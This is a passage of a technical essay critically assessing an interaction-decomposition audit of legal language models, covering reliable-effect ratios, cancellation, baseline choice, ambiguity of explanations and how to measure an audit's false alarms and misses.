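In these nine cases, the average ratio is 58% for SaulLM and 56% for BAI-Law, so more than half of the effect was acceptable under the rules. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate particular flaws, so these averages don't refute the main finding. But the ratios vary widely, and an average over a dataset can hide cases in which a model relies mostly on the wrong things. SaulLM has the higher ratio in five cases and BAI-Law in four, so neither model is consistently better.

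The second finding concerns cancellation between positive effects, which support the answer, and negative effects, which count against it. To measure cancellation, the researchers sum the AND effects and the OR effects separately, keeping their signs. They then divide the combined size of the two sums by the total absolute effect and subtract the result from 1. If every effect has the same sign, cancellation is 0%.

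| Dataset | Qwen | DeepSeek | Legal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAIL2018 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 62.7% (BAI-Law) |
| LeCaRD | 78.7% | 65.6% | 85.4% (BAI-Law) |
| LEVEN | 78.4% | 77.6% | 83.7% (BAI-Law) |
| LegalBench | 75.3% | 83.1% | 76.6% (SaulLM) |
| LexGLUE | 98.3% | 96.2% | 30.0% (SaulLM) |

Cancellation exceeds 60% in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the average is 77%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as ambiguity in the models' judgments and add that more reliable large models usually show less of it. The table can't support the second claim, because all four models are similarly modest in size and the smallest has the lowest figure.

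The first claim is also doubtful. A careful judge would find facts on both sides of many cases, so a decomposition of that judge's reasoning would show cancellation too. Some cancellation also comes from the notation. For the film review with "boring" and "disappointing", the same rule shows 67% cancellation when described with AND and none when described with OR.

Heavy cancellation makes the ratio less informative. The effects sum to the difference between the score for the complete case and the score with all ten phrases masked. For Qwen on the European Court cases, this difference was at most about 2% of the total absolute effect, so the ratio there almost entirely describes effects that cancelled out.

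Most of the effect came from low-order interactions, meaning single phrases and small groups of phrases. The researchers conclude that the models guess from a few local words instead of using the whole case.

### Andy's case

SaulLM's ratio of 41.5% in Andy's case depends heavily on two rejected effects, +0.93 for "with a shovel" and −1.04 for "death". The absolute values of all effects shown for this case add up to about 6.7, so these two make up about 30% of the total.

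Chen and colleagues conclude that the model memorises which judgments go with sensitive words, such as the names of weapons, and doesn't work out who did what. That explanation fits the effect of the shovel well, since a weapon makes an assault more likely. The effect of "death" looks more like a sensible association applied to the wrong person, because a death usually points to a more serious charge than assault.

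The two effects also nearly cancel. Together they change the score by −0.12, which lowers the odds of "Assault" by about 11% if the answer is a single token. Without them, the ratio would be about 59%. Much of the apparent flaw therefore has little influence on this answer, though it could matter more if Bob swung the shovel and nobody died.

The labels are also open to argument. Andy and Bob are co-defendants who deceived Charlie together before the quarrel. If a court found that they had attacked him together, many legal systems would let it hold Andy responsible for some of what Bob did, which would make the shovel and the death relevant to Andy's charge. Counting just those two separate effects as reliable would raise the ratio to about 71%. The experts' reading is reasonable on the facts given, but the ratio does not allow for other legal views.

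BAI-Law judged the original Chinese text, while SaulLM judged a translation. BAI-Law answered "Intentional Injury", which the researchers consider correct under Chinese law. Its accepted effects included +0.33 for "slightly injured" and +0.17 for "bit", and "death" again had the opposite effect, at −0.43. Its ratio of 44.5% is three points higher than SaulLM's, but the language, legal system and answer also differed, so the gap is weak evidence of which model has better logic.

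### What an indifferent model would score

Whether 41.5% is low depends on what a model would score without using the labels. Chen and colleagues do not report this baseline, so the figures below come from a separate calculation.

A model that gave each of the ten phrases an equal separate effect, with no interactions between them, would score 40% in Andy's case, because four of the ten phrases are relevant. SaulLM scored 41.5%, so by this measure it drew on Andy's acts barely more than if it had treated all ten phrases alike.

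The reference value changes if the equal effects belong to larger groups. It also depends on how many phrases of each type a case contains:

| Equal effects for all | Andy's case | Coma case | Robbery case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single phrases | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| AND pairs | 31% | 67% | 53% |
| AND groups of three | 17% | 83% | 71% |
| OR groups of any size | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| SaulLM's actual ratio | 41.5% | 76.9% | 81.4% |

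Andy's case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases. The coma case has four relevant and six irrelevant phrases, and the robbery case has three relevant and seven irrelevant. Larger AND groups pass more easily when no phrase is forbidden, because they are more likely to include a relevant phrase, but they usually fail when several phrases are forbidden.

This makes it risky to compare ratios between cases. Some of the gap between 41.5% and 76.9% comes from the forbidden labels, which the coma case doesn't have. Still, the models rely mostly on low-order interactions, so the single-phrase row is probably the best guide. SaulLM scores far above that row in the coma and robbery cases, which is evidence that the model favours the phrases lawyers care about.

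The choice of phrases can also change the ratio without any change in the model. For the same indifferent model in Andy's case:

- Leaving out the two irrelevant phrases raises the ratio from 40% to 50%.
- Leaving out Bob's four phrases raises it to 67%.
- Merging Bob's four phrases into one raises it to 57%.
- Adding two more irrelevant phrases lowers it to 33%.

None of these choices is far-fetched. In another example, the researchers treat "Charlie stabbed Bob with a knife" as a single phrase, whereas in Andy's case they split "hit" from "with a shovel". They also deliberately inserted irrelevant phrases into some cases. This is a fair way to test whether such phrases affect a model's output, but the ratio then partly measures how many of them the case contains.

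An auditor could reduce this problem by setting the rules for choosing and splitting phrases before running the model, and by reporting each ratio next to its reference value. Otherwise, a developer could pick the phrases after seeing the effects and raise the ratio considerably without improving the model.

### The occupation case

In the robbery case, two men with a knife rob Andy of his belongings as he walks home after a day's work. All 16 experts labeled the phrases "holding a knife", "robbed" and "belongings" as relevant and the other seven, including Andy's occupation, as irrelevant.

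Changing Andy's occupation from "a judge" to "a volunteer" changed SaulLM's answer from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". Its ratio for "Robbery" still rose from 81.4% to 84.0%, so an auditor who relied on the ratio alone would have preferred the version SaulLM got wrong.

The AND rule is partly to blame. One interaction combined the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings", and its effect was 0.22 when the victim was a judge but 0.06 when he was a volunteer. The audit is meant to expose this kind of influence, since a victim's job shouldn't affect whether taking his property at knifepoint is robbery. But the method counted the whole effect as reliable because "belongings" is relevant and no phrase in the group is forbidden. It counted only the separate 0.19 effect of "a judge" as unreliable. Labelling the occupation forbidden would have fixed this, as would dividing AND effects among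 the phrases, which the method already does for OR effects.

The ratio also gives no extra weight to more worrying influences. For the judge, the harmless phrase "a day's work" had a separate effect of 0.67, more than three times that of the occupation. The ratio counts both as unreliable in proportion to their effects, although a court would worry much more about bias towards certain victims.

Chen and colleagues write that the interactions containing the occupation were important factors in changing the answer, but the size of the change makes this less certain. If the answer is a single token, a fall from 0.22 to 0.06 cuts the odds of "Robbery" by about 15%, which would change the answer only if "Robbery" and "Not mentioned" were already close in probability.

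The results for other occupations fit the explanation poorly. With a lawyer or a policeman as the victim, SaulLM still answered "Robbery", but with a programmer it answered "Not mentioned". Yet the programmer's occupation had a separate effect of 0.20 and an effect of 0.22 in the three-phrase group, nearly identical to the judge's. If those interactions decided the answer, SaulLM should have given the same answer for the programmer as for the judge.

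More likely, the occupation changed the score of "Not mentioned", which the researchers did not decompose. The prompt asked for the specific charge, but the text doesn't include one, so "Not mentioned" may reflect a literal reading of the question.

Only the occupation differed, so the change of answer is still good evidence of a fault, but the ratio added nothing to that evidence. BAI-Law answered "Robbery" for all five occupations, although the separate effect of the occupation ranged from 0.11 for the policeman to 0.29 for the judge. An occupation can evidently influence the score without changing the answer.

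In another case, the defendant steals a package from a postal warehouse. Changing his occupation from lawyer to programmer switched SaulLM's answer from "Larceny" to "Theft" and lowered its ratio from 63.7% to 57.3%. The two words are nearly synonyms in ordinary legal use, so this is weaker evidence of bias than the robbery case.

### The claim about long-chain reasoning

Chen and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from the low-order interactions. They write that the finding challenges the assumption that language models can do long-chain reasoning. They also write that the apparent reasoning in chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, consists of simple interactions between local words.

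To test this claim, the researchers would have had to score the answer after the model had written some reasoning, but they didn't. In their prompt for the CAIL2018 cases, they ask for the charge in one word and end with "Answer: The specific charge is". They score only the tokens of the charge that comes next, so the model can't write any reasoning first. This matters most for the DeepSeek model, because its developers trained it to reason at length before answering and the audit measured what it does when forced to answer immediately.

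In *Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini on legal tasks from 83.2% to 94.5%. The other three models tested also improved, but still misclassified some legal questions. Findings about immediate answers may therefore not carry over to answers that follow reasoning. These gains don't prove that the written steps faithfully describe how the models reached their answers.

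The order of an interaction is also a poor measure of the length of a chain of reasoning, because it counts the input phrases that act together rather than the steps. A lawyer might need five steps to get from a victim's age to the correct charge, but if age is the only fact that matters, the interaction has order 1. In contrast, a model could memorise a combination of six phrases and recognise it in one step. Low-order interactions are compatible with both guessing from keywords and sound reasoning about facts that each count separately.

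A better test would examine the reasoning itself. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* does this for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which also supplied some of the cases for the interaction audit. The researchers vary how strongly the prompt suggests what legally meaningful reasoning looks like, and use people and language models to assess the responses. An interaction audit could complement such a study by masking phrases in the case, letting the model reason afresh each time and scoring the final charge. That would take far more computation, and chance variation between the reasoning texts would add noise to every effect.

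### A risk warning or a benchmark

The researchers present the study as a risk warning. They acknowledge that they can't cover all legal cases and that laws differ between countries, but they aim to give enough examples to alert other researchers to the problem. They write that current models represent cases too poorly to support a benchmark of detailed interactions, and they consider it hard to compare models meaningfully when every model has so many problematic interactions.

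Their evidence is enough for a warning, which needs only credible examples. SaulLM's use of Bob's shovel in judging Andy is one, even if its exact share of the total is debatable.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues go further and call the ratio "a quantitative metric for reliability" and a tool for auditing models. An auditor would need a pass mark to certify a model with it, but Chen and colleagues do not propose one. A single mark would also be hard to justify. With a mark of 75%, SaulLM would have passed in the robbery case for both the judge and the volunteer, even though it got the volunteer's case wrong.

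They also suggest using the ratio in training, by giving more weight to examples that a model gets right for bad reasons, or by rewarding reliable interactions directly. This might improve the model's logic, but it would make the ratio weaker evidence in a later audit. For instance, a model could learn to combine an occupation with "belongings" instead of ignoring the occupation, and the AND rule would then classify the same bias as reliable. An auditor of a model trained this way would need a different test, or at least labels and rules that the developer had not used in training.

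## Checking that the explanation describes the model

SaulLM's ratio of 41.5% in Andy's case measures a property of a list of effects, and it applies to SaulLM's reasoning only if that list describes what the model computes when it reads the case. An auditor can test whether it does before involving any experts, and several of the tests need only the scores from the extraction.

### An exact match cannot fail

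The matching theorem doesn't help here because it holds for any function. Similarly, an accountant who converts monthly sales into month-to-month changes can always recover the original figures, but doing so doesn't explain why customers came.

Whether an audit finds an interaction can depend on the scale the auditor chooses. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of 0 and adds 2 for each of two phrases. On that scale, each phrase has an effect of 2 and the pair has no additional effect. An auditor who decomposes the probability instead gets 0.50 with neither phrase, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so the pair has an additional effect of −0.28. Both decompositions match the model's output exactly, though only the second contains an interaction.

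This matters because Zhang and colleagues allow a classifier's output to be measured either as log-odds or as the raw score that the network computes for each class before converting the scores into probabilities. These two scales can produce different interactions whenever part of the input also changes the scores of competing answers.

### What sparsity adds

Sparsity is better evidence because algebra doesn't guarantee it. But a short list doesn't show that the model works by detecting the listed groups. Zhang and colleagues concede that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation, and describe their method as projecting a network's real inference patterns onto the space of interactions.

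Some simple rules also need long lists of effects. Suppose a medical model makes a diagnosis when at least five of nine symptoms are present, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model only has to count, but describing it with AND effects takes 256 of them, one for every group of five or more symptoms. The effects are +1 for each group of five, −5 for each group of six, +15 for each group of seven, −35 for each group of eight, and +70 for all nine. Together they match every score, but none of them resembles counting to five. The sudden jump between four and five symptoms is the kind of behaviour the smoothness condition is meant to exclude.

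Ren and colleagues expect sparsity when the task requires a network to make smooth judgments about partly hidden inputs. That requirement is natural for recognising a dog behind a fence, but less so in law, where a single missing fact, such as a death, should sometimes change the answer abruptly.

The evidence for sparsity could also be stronger. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the scores with 100 interactions (R² = 0.997), but they chose those interactions using the same masked inputs on which they measured the fit. They also added a constant to reduce the error from dropping the other effects. An auditor could instead fit a sparse list of interactions to 800 of the masked inputs and use it to predict the scores of the other 224. A fit does not automatically match scores it never used, so good predictions would be evidence of sparsity. For comparison, the auditor should repeat the procedure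 with randomly shuffled scores, which the fit ought to fail to predict.

### Masked inputs and baseline values

Only one of the 1,024 inputs is a real case. The others contain baseline embeddings, which need not correspond to any word. A network can behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, so the effects may partly reflect that behavior and not just how the model processes real cases.

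Low-order AND effects are especially prone to this problem. The AND effect of a single phrase compares a text in which all ten phrases are masked with one in which only that phrase is visible. A court would be more interested in the effect of removing only that phrase from the full case, which can be quite different. In the earlier braking example, the pedestrian has an AND effect of 2, but removing the pedestrian from the full scene lowers the score from 5 to 1, because it also removes the effects of two larger groups that include the pedestrian.

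The auditor already has the scores needed for a useful check. For each phrase, the auditor can use the salient interactions to predict how much the score should fall when only that phrase is masked, then compare the prediction with the actual fall. The ten inputs with a single phrase masked are the closest to the real case.

Suppose a model treats complete texts differently from fragments, and its score for the complete case is 3 higher than its behaviour on fragments would suggest. That score enters only the AND effect of the group containing all ten phrases, so the AND formula assigns the whole 3 to that group. (An OR description would spread it over more than a thousand effects, which the optimiser would avoid.) A large order-ten effect therefore suggests that masked inputs are a poor guide to the real one. But the legal audit's scoring rules can hide this problem, because they count the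 effect as fully reliable if a case has at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones, as in the coma case.

The baseline value can change the result even if the model handles masked inputs sensibly. For example, a model might multiply the seriousness of an injury, 3, by the danger of a weapon, 2, to get a score of 6. The injury is relevant to the defendant's charge, but someone else held the weapon, so the weapon is forbidden. The table shows the AND effects when masking replaces both values with 0 and when it replaces both with 1.

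| | Baseline 0 | Baseline 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting score | 0 | 1 |
| Injury | 0 | 2 |
| Weapon | 0 | 1 |
| Injury and weapon | 6 | 2 |
| Reliable-effect ratio | 0% | 40% |

Both columns show the same model and case. With a baseline of 0, the model appears to rely entirely on an illegitimate combination, but with a baseline of 1, two-fifths of the effect is legitimate.

"No injury" and "a slight injury" are both reasonable alternatives to a serious one, so neither baseline is wrong, but they answer different questions. Published studies use various baselines. For example, *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on deep neural networks, replaces a masked variable with its average value across inputs, except in text, where it uses a special embedding.

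An auditor can measure how much the choice of baseline matters by repeating the extraction with several baselines. Some should be real alternatives, such as replacing "with a shovel" with "with his fist", so that the model always receives ordinary sentences. Each additional baseline takes another 1,024 runs per case. If the ratio moves from 40% to 70%, it depends on the baseline as well as the model.

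### Two explanations of the same scores

Even with the baseline fixed, different lists can match the scores equally well. In the film review pattern, the score is 1 if at least one of two phrases, a and b, is present, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a is relevant and b is forbidden.

| | AND effects only | With an OR effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | +1 | 0 |
| b | +1 | 0 |
| a and b | −1 | 0 |
| a or b | 0 | +1 |
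| Total absolute effect | 3 | 1 |
| Reliable part | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reliable-effect ratio | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both lists reproduce every score, but the ratios differ because the scoring rules exclude the AND pair and count half of the OR effect.

The method's defenders can reply that the auditor isn't free to choose between these lists, because the optimiser minimises the total absolute effect and so picks the OR description. This reply works for this model, since no other split has a total as low as 1.

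It fails for an even simpler model, which adds one point for a and one for b. The obvious description gives each phrase an effect of +1, but an OR effect of +1 for "a or b" and an AND effect of +1 for "a and b" fit equally well. If one phrase is present, only the OR effect applies and the score is 1. If both are present, both effects apply and the score is 2. The total absolute effect is 2 in either description, so minimising that total doesn't favour either. The ratio is 1/2 for the separate effects and 1/4 for the combined ones. Blends of the two descriptions also total 2, so the ratio can take any value in between.

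Such ties are common. With two parts, a tie occurs whenever each part raises the score on its own and the two together score more than either alone. An optimiser that starts from an even split between AND and OR would keep the separate effects in this example, because that split already gives the lowest possible total. From another starting point, it could stop at a different list. This is probably one reason Chen, Lou and colleagues found an overlap of only 21% between two extractions from BERT. They call the ambiguity "ubiquitous and unavoidable" in real networks.

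Running the optimiser from many starting points samples the tied lists, but the auditor can also calculate the full range of the ratio. All tied lists have the same total absolute effect, so before the auditor drops any small effects, only the reliable part of the ratio can vary. No effect changes sign between tied lists, so the auditor can find the lowest and highest ratios by linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly at this size. A range of 40% to 43% would be harmless, but a range of 25% to 50% would mean the ratio mostly reflects where the optimiser stopped.

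The auditor could also adopt a tie-breaking rule, such as preferring smaller groups. This would make the results repeatable, but the auditor still couldn't tell which of the tied lists the model uses, because they predict the same score for every masked input.

### Whether interactions carry over to other inputs and models

If interactions reflect something a network has learned, the same ones should appear in different inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50 faces with eyeglasses from the CelebA collection. They divided each face into nine parts, such as the nose and the chin. They also tested PointNet on 100 motorbike scans from ShapeNet. For each network, they listed the 100 interactions that were most often salient. On average, the list covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

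Nine parts allow 1,022 AND and OR groups, so a random list of 100 would cover about 10% of the salient interactions. The reported results are far better, but a random list is a weak comparison because only 90 of the possible groups contain one or two parts. If most salient interactions are that small, a list of 100 could cover most of them whatever the network had learned. The researchers also don't describe a separate set of inputs for testing the list, so they probably tested it on the same inputs they used to choose it. A better control would be a list built from a network trained for a different task.

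The test also requires inputs with corresponding parts, such as the nose in every face. A detail in one legal case, such as a shovel, is missing from most others, so this evidence doesn't transfer easily to the legal audit.

Different models also share interactions. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They counted an AND interaction as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. Interactions involving single phrases or pairs were shared most often. But the researchers tested only cases where both models already agreed on the most probable next word.

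They also used a procedure for extracting shared interactions. The version that Chen, Lou and colleagues developed penalises mainly the larger of the two models' effects for each group, so finding the same group in both models adds little to the penalty. When they extracted interactions from two BERT models separately, the overlap was much lower. Some of the reported sharing may therefore come from the extraction procedure.

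The most persuasive evidence concerns generalisation. Zhang and colleagues split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a standard image collection, in half and trained a VGG-16 classifier on each half. They called an interaction generalisable if it was salient in both networks with the same sign, a definition He and colleagues also use. More than 70% of the first-order effect was generalisable, compared with 32.75% at order six. Overall, the proportion was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones. Algebra can't explain why two networks trained on different images share so many effects.

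However, noise may explain part of the decline with order. If all scores are equally noisy, a sixth-order effect contains about 5.7 times as much noise as a first-order effect. High-order effects would then match less often even if the underlying patterns generalised equally well.

An interaction can also generalise without being legitimate. If most photographs of a certain fish show an angler's hands, both networks may learn to use the hands, and the test would count that shortcut as generalisable. Low-order effects generalised best in the image classifiers, which complicates the legal audit's interpretation of such effects as a sign that models guess from a few words. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat low order as a fault in itself.

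The transfer results are decent evidence that interactions capture stable patterns in behaviour, which is useful for predicting what a model will do. They are much weaker evidence about the mechanism that produces the behaviour, because they compare only scores on masked inputs.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Feature attribution is an older kind of explanation that gives each feature of the input a single number. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that a large class of these methods can do no better than guessing at some common tasks. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear:

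- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

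Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a model's score. For a test based only on the attribution, the probabilities of correctly answering "raise" and correctly answering "lower" can't add up to more than 1 in the worst case over possible models. If the test is right 90% of the time for every model whose score would rise, it is right at most 10% of the time for some model whose score would fall. The applicant could do as well by ignoring the model and guessing "raise" 90% of the time.

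The proof constructs two models, one whose output rises near the applicant's income and one whose output falls there. It then changes each model only far from that income, where the baseline lies, until both have the same attribution. This works if the feature can take many values, the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of models is flexible enough to allow these changes, as neural networks are. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing.

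The theorem applies fully to Shapley values, including those an auditor calculates from interactions. It doesn't apply to the list of interactions itself, which has a number for every group of parts instead of one for each part. In particular, the theorem doesn't limit what the complete list can show about masking, because each part is either masked or unmasked and the list gives the exact score for every combination.

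But the weakness behind the theorem still applies to questions about any other change. The list depends on the model's behaviour at 1,024 inputs, and two models that agree on all of them can respond in opposite ways to a slightly less serious injury or a different weapon. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Changing "a judge" to "a volunteer" was a query of this kind.

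*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated group, so a faithful ranking has to change from model to model. The result covers only rankings, so it does not rule out a faithful list of interactions for one fixed model. It does suggest that an auditor should repeat the audit after retraining, since the new model may be equally accurate but rely on different features.

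### Whether circuits are more unique

Looking inside the network may not settle these ambiguities. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and then tried every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each with an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that implement them. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to neurons so that the neurons responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted, with at least one match for each algorithm.

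The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. These are all toy networks, and checking every circuit in a large model is infeasible.

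These results don't apply to interactions, because interactions don't describe where a computation happens. The decomposition gives a single answer for the XOR network. When both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, the smallest total comes from an OR effect of +1 and an AND effect of −1, which together mean "either, but not both". All the competing circuits lead to this list because they have the same outputs. The decomposition avoids their ambiguity because it doesn't identify which circuit the network uses.

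Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it only has to predict a model's behaviour or help someone control it, several explanations can be equally good. That view is reasonable for debugging, but having several explanations is still a problem for an audit score, because the tied lists for the additive model predict the same behaviour and have different ratios.

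*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) distinguishes non-identifiability from instability. Circuits extracted from the same model with resampled data can overlap very little, but some of that variation may be noise that more data would remove. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. The additive model is an example for interactions, since the auditor knows all of its scores and still can't choose between the lists.

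Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how such variation affects an audit's conclusions. He extracted circuits from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, for the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. He varied seven analytic choices, using only options from published work, and converted each circuit into a standard statement about how the model reaches its decisions. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The two most common statements contradicted each other, since one attributed the behaviour to the early layers and the other to the late layers.

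The metric for evaluating circuits was the most influential choice, but standardising it still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. For circuits of equal size, statements that named only the layers differed in 27.1% of pairs, less often than for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain real information, but not enough to support a consistent statement. The study is a single-author preprint and covers one model and one task.

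An auditor can apply Mahale's procedure to interactions, though his percentages don't carry over. The auditor could pick three defensible lists of phrases, three baselines, five starting points for the optimiser, two tolerances and two salience thresholds, giving 180 combinations. Only the phrases and baselines require new model runs, so each case takes 9,216 runs. The auditor would then report how many combinations support the audit's conclusion, for example that most of the effect rests on legitimate grounds. Even at his loosest tolerance, Mahale would accept a conclusion only if at least 80% of the combinations supported it.

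## Counting false alarms and misses

If an auditor repeats the extraction with several baselines and starting points, and Bob's shovel raises the score for Andy's offence every time, the finding is stable. But a court still wouldn't know whether this effect leads to wrong judgments, or how many worse faults the audit missed. To measure how often an audit raises false alarms or misses faults, someone has to run it on models whose faults they already know.

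### What an error rate requires

A tester needs both faulty and clean models to evaluate an audit. The detection rate is the share of faulty models that the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. An audit that flags every model has a perfect detection rate, so neither rate is very informative alone.

The tester also has to confirm that each model meant to have a fault actually has it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the correct answer in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. If researchers add a hospital's tag to every X-ray of one class, the tag predicts the class in the training data, but a model may not use it. An audit that reports no reliance on the tag would then be correct.

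Flagging the tag can be a false alarm even if the tag influences the model. If none of the hospitals that use the model put tags on their X-rays, the flag is accurate but irrelevant to the model's release. The tester therefore needs realistic cases as well as suitable models.

The rates also depend on what the tester counts. Suppose an audit wrongly flags 5% of harmless interactions. If a decision has ten salient interactions and the errors are independent, about 40% of faultless decisions get at least one flag. Over 100 decisions, a false flag is practically certain, so a rule that fails a model for any flag would fail every model.

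Statisticians call the probability of at least one false flag the family-wise error rate. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) measures it for a different kind of audit, which looks for interactions, meaning personal attributes that jointly change how a language model answers when it plays a persona. The benchmark's main procedure takes real answers from three models and rebuilds each one from the overall average plus the average shift for each of the persona's six attributes, then adds back the unexplained remainder with a random sign. The rebuilt data contain no interactions, so any flag is false. The researchers then plant interactions in known places and measure how many a method finds and how many of its flags are correct.

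### Testing interaction decomposition

No published study seems to have planted a fault in a model and counted how often AND-OR decomposition finds it, although one may exist. Chen and colleagues inserted emotional words and occupations into legal cases but planted no faults in the models, so their results give neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

The robbery case allows a very rough count, because the victim's occupation shouldn't affect the answer:

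| Victim's occupation | SaulLM's answer | Reliable-effect ratio for "Robbery" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | Robbery | 81.4% |
| Lawyer | Robbery | 82.6% |
| Programmer | Not mentioned | 82.9% |
| Volunteer | Not mentioned | 84.0% |
| Policeman | Robbery | 84.2% |

A pass mark of 84.1% would catch both wrong answers, but it would also reject two of the three right ones. When each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher ratio in only two of the six pairs. Five versions of one case are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a ratio that tracked this fault well should have separated right answers from wrong ones better than this.

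Another approach is to replace the model with a formula. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) does this for other measures of interaction, using eight formulas with known structure, such as

f = x₁ + x₂ + 5·x₃·x₄

Only x₃ and x₄ interact here. The researchers first apply the explanation method to the formula itself, so any error comes from the method. They then apply it to models trained on data from the formula, where some errors may come from interactions the model learned wrongly. They measure false positives as the largest score of any non-interacting pair, divided by the standard deviation of f.

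AND-OR decomposition can fail this test even on the formula itself. Each variable is 0 when masked and 1 when visible. The obvious list gives x₁ and x₂ an effect of 1 each and the pair x₃ and x₄ an effect of 5. But the first two terms form the additive model described earlier, so a tied list replaces their separate effects with an OR effect and an AND effect of 1 each. The AND effect is a false interaction, and its size is 0.44 standard deviations of f across the 16 masked inputs.

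A test on real models would also be feasible. Researchers could fine-tune 20 copies of a legal model on cases where the victim's occupation determines the charge, and another 20 on the same cases with the occupations shuffled. They would confirm the fault by swapping occupations in new cases, then give all 40 models to auditors who don't know what the fault is or which models have it. With 100 cases per model and ten phrases per case, the extraction would take about 4.1 million model runs. The auditors would have to decide in advance which results count as a flag, because the ratio has no agreed pass mark.

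### Planted cues in image classifiers

Researchers have run planted-fault tests on older kinds of explanation, mainly for image classifiers. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) considered faults in the training data, the model and the inputs it receives after training. The explanations could show that a model relied on the background of an image, but they did not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples.

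One class of methods didn't respond to changes in the network's higher layers, so it couldn't detect a partial reset of a trained network. Interaction decomposition should avoid this weakness, because resetting those layers changes the scores it decomposes. Adebayo also found that people failed to identify defective models from feature attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

In the 2020 experiments, the tester knew which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues removed that advantage in 2022. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of a single class.

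To confirm the fault, they added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to that class and measured the share that moved into it. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and clean if fewer than 10% moved for every class and cue. They counted models in between as neither, so the experiment covers only strong faults. A weaker fault, such as an occupation that changes a verdict in a third of cases, would probably be harder to find.

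The researchers then compared explanations from faulty and clean models:

| Explanations compared | What high similarity means |
| --- | --- |
| The faulty model's explanation of an image with the cue, and an ideal one that highlights only the cue | The method can confirm a known cue |
| The faulty and clean models' explanations of images without the cue | The method is unlikely to warn of an unknown cue |
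| The faulty and clean models' explanations of images with the cue | The method is prone to false alarms |

For feature attribution, they measured similarity with an index of how alike two images look. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and more than 0.75 is high. These scores are not error rates, so 0.6 in the last row doesn't mean that 60% of clean models cause false alarms. To get an error rate, someone would have to look at each explanation and decide whether the model is faulty.

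The researchers therefore also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

Only concept activation helped people detect the fault, and only when they had received the warning and the cue was visible. This method measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, so the user must already suspect something. The legal audit has a similar limitation, because experts choose the phrases.

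*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a measure comparable across all types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had used image similarity for feature attributions and a statistical test for concept activation and training-example rankings, so it is hard to say which method did best.

Both papers may be right, since people can overlook a measurable trace that a fault leaves in an explanation. However, the trace is easier to find by comparing the faulty model with a clean one, and an auditor of a commercial model rarely has a clean copy.

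### When flagged effects cancel

In Andy's case, the effects of "with a shovel" (+0.93) and "death" (−1.04) add 1.97 to the total absolute effect but nearly cancel in the score. Both flags look like false alarms if judged by this answer alone.

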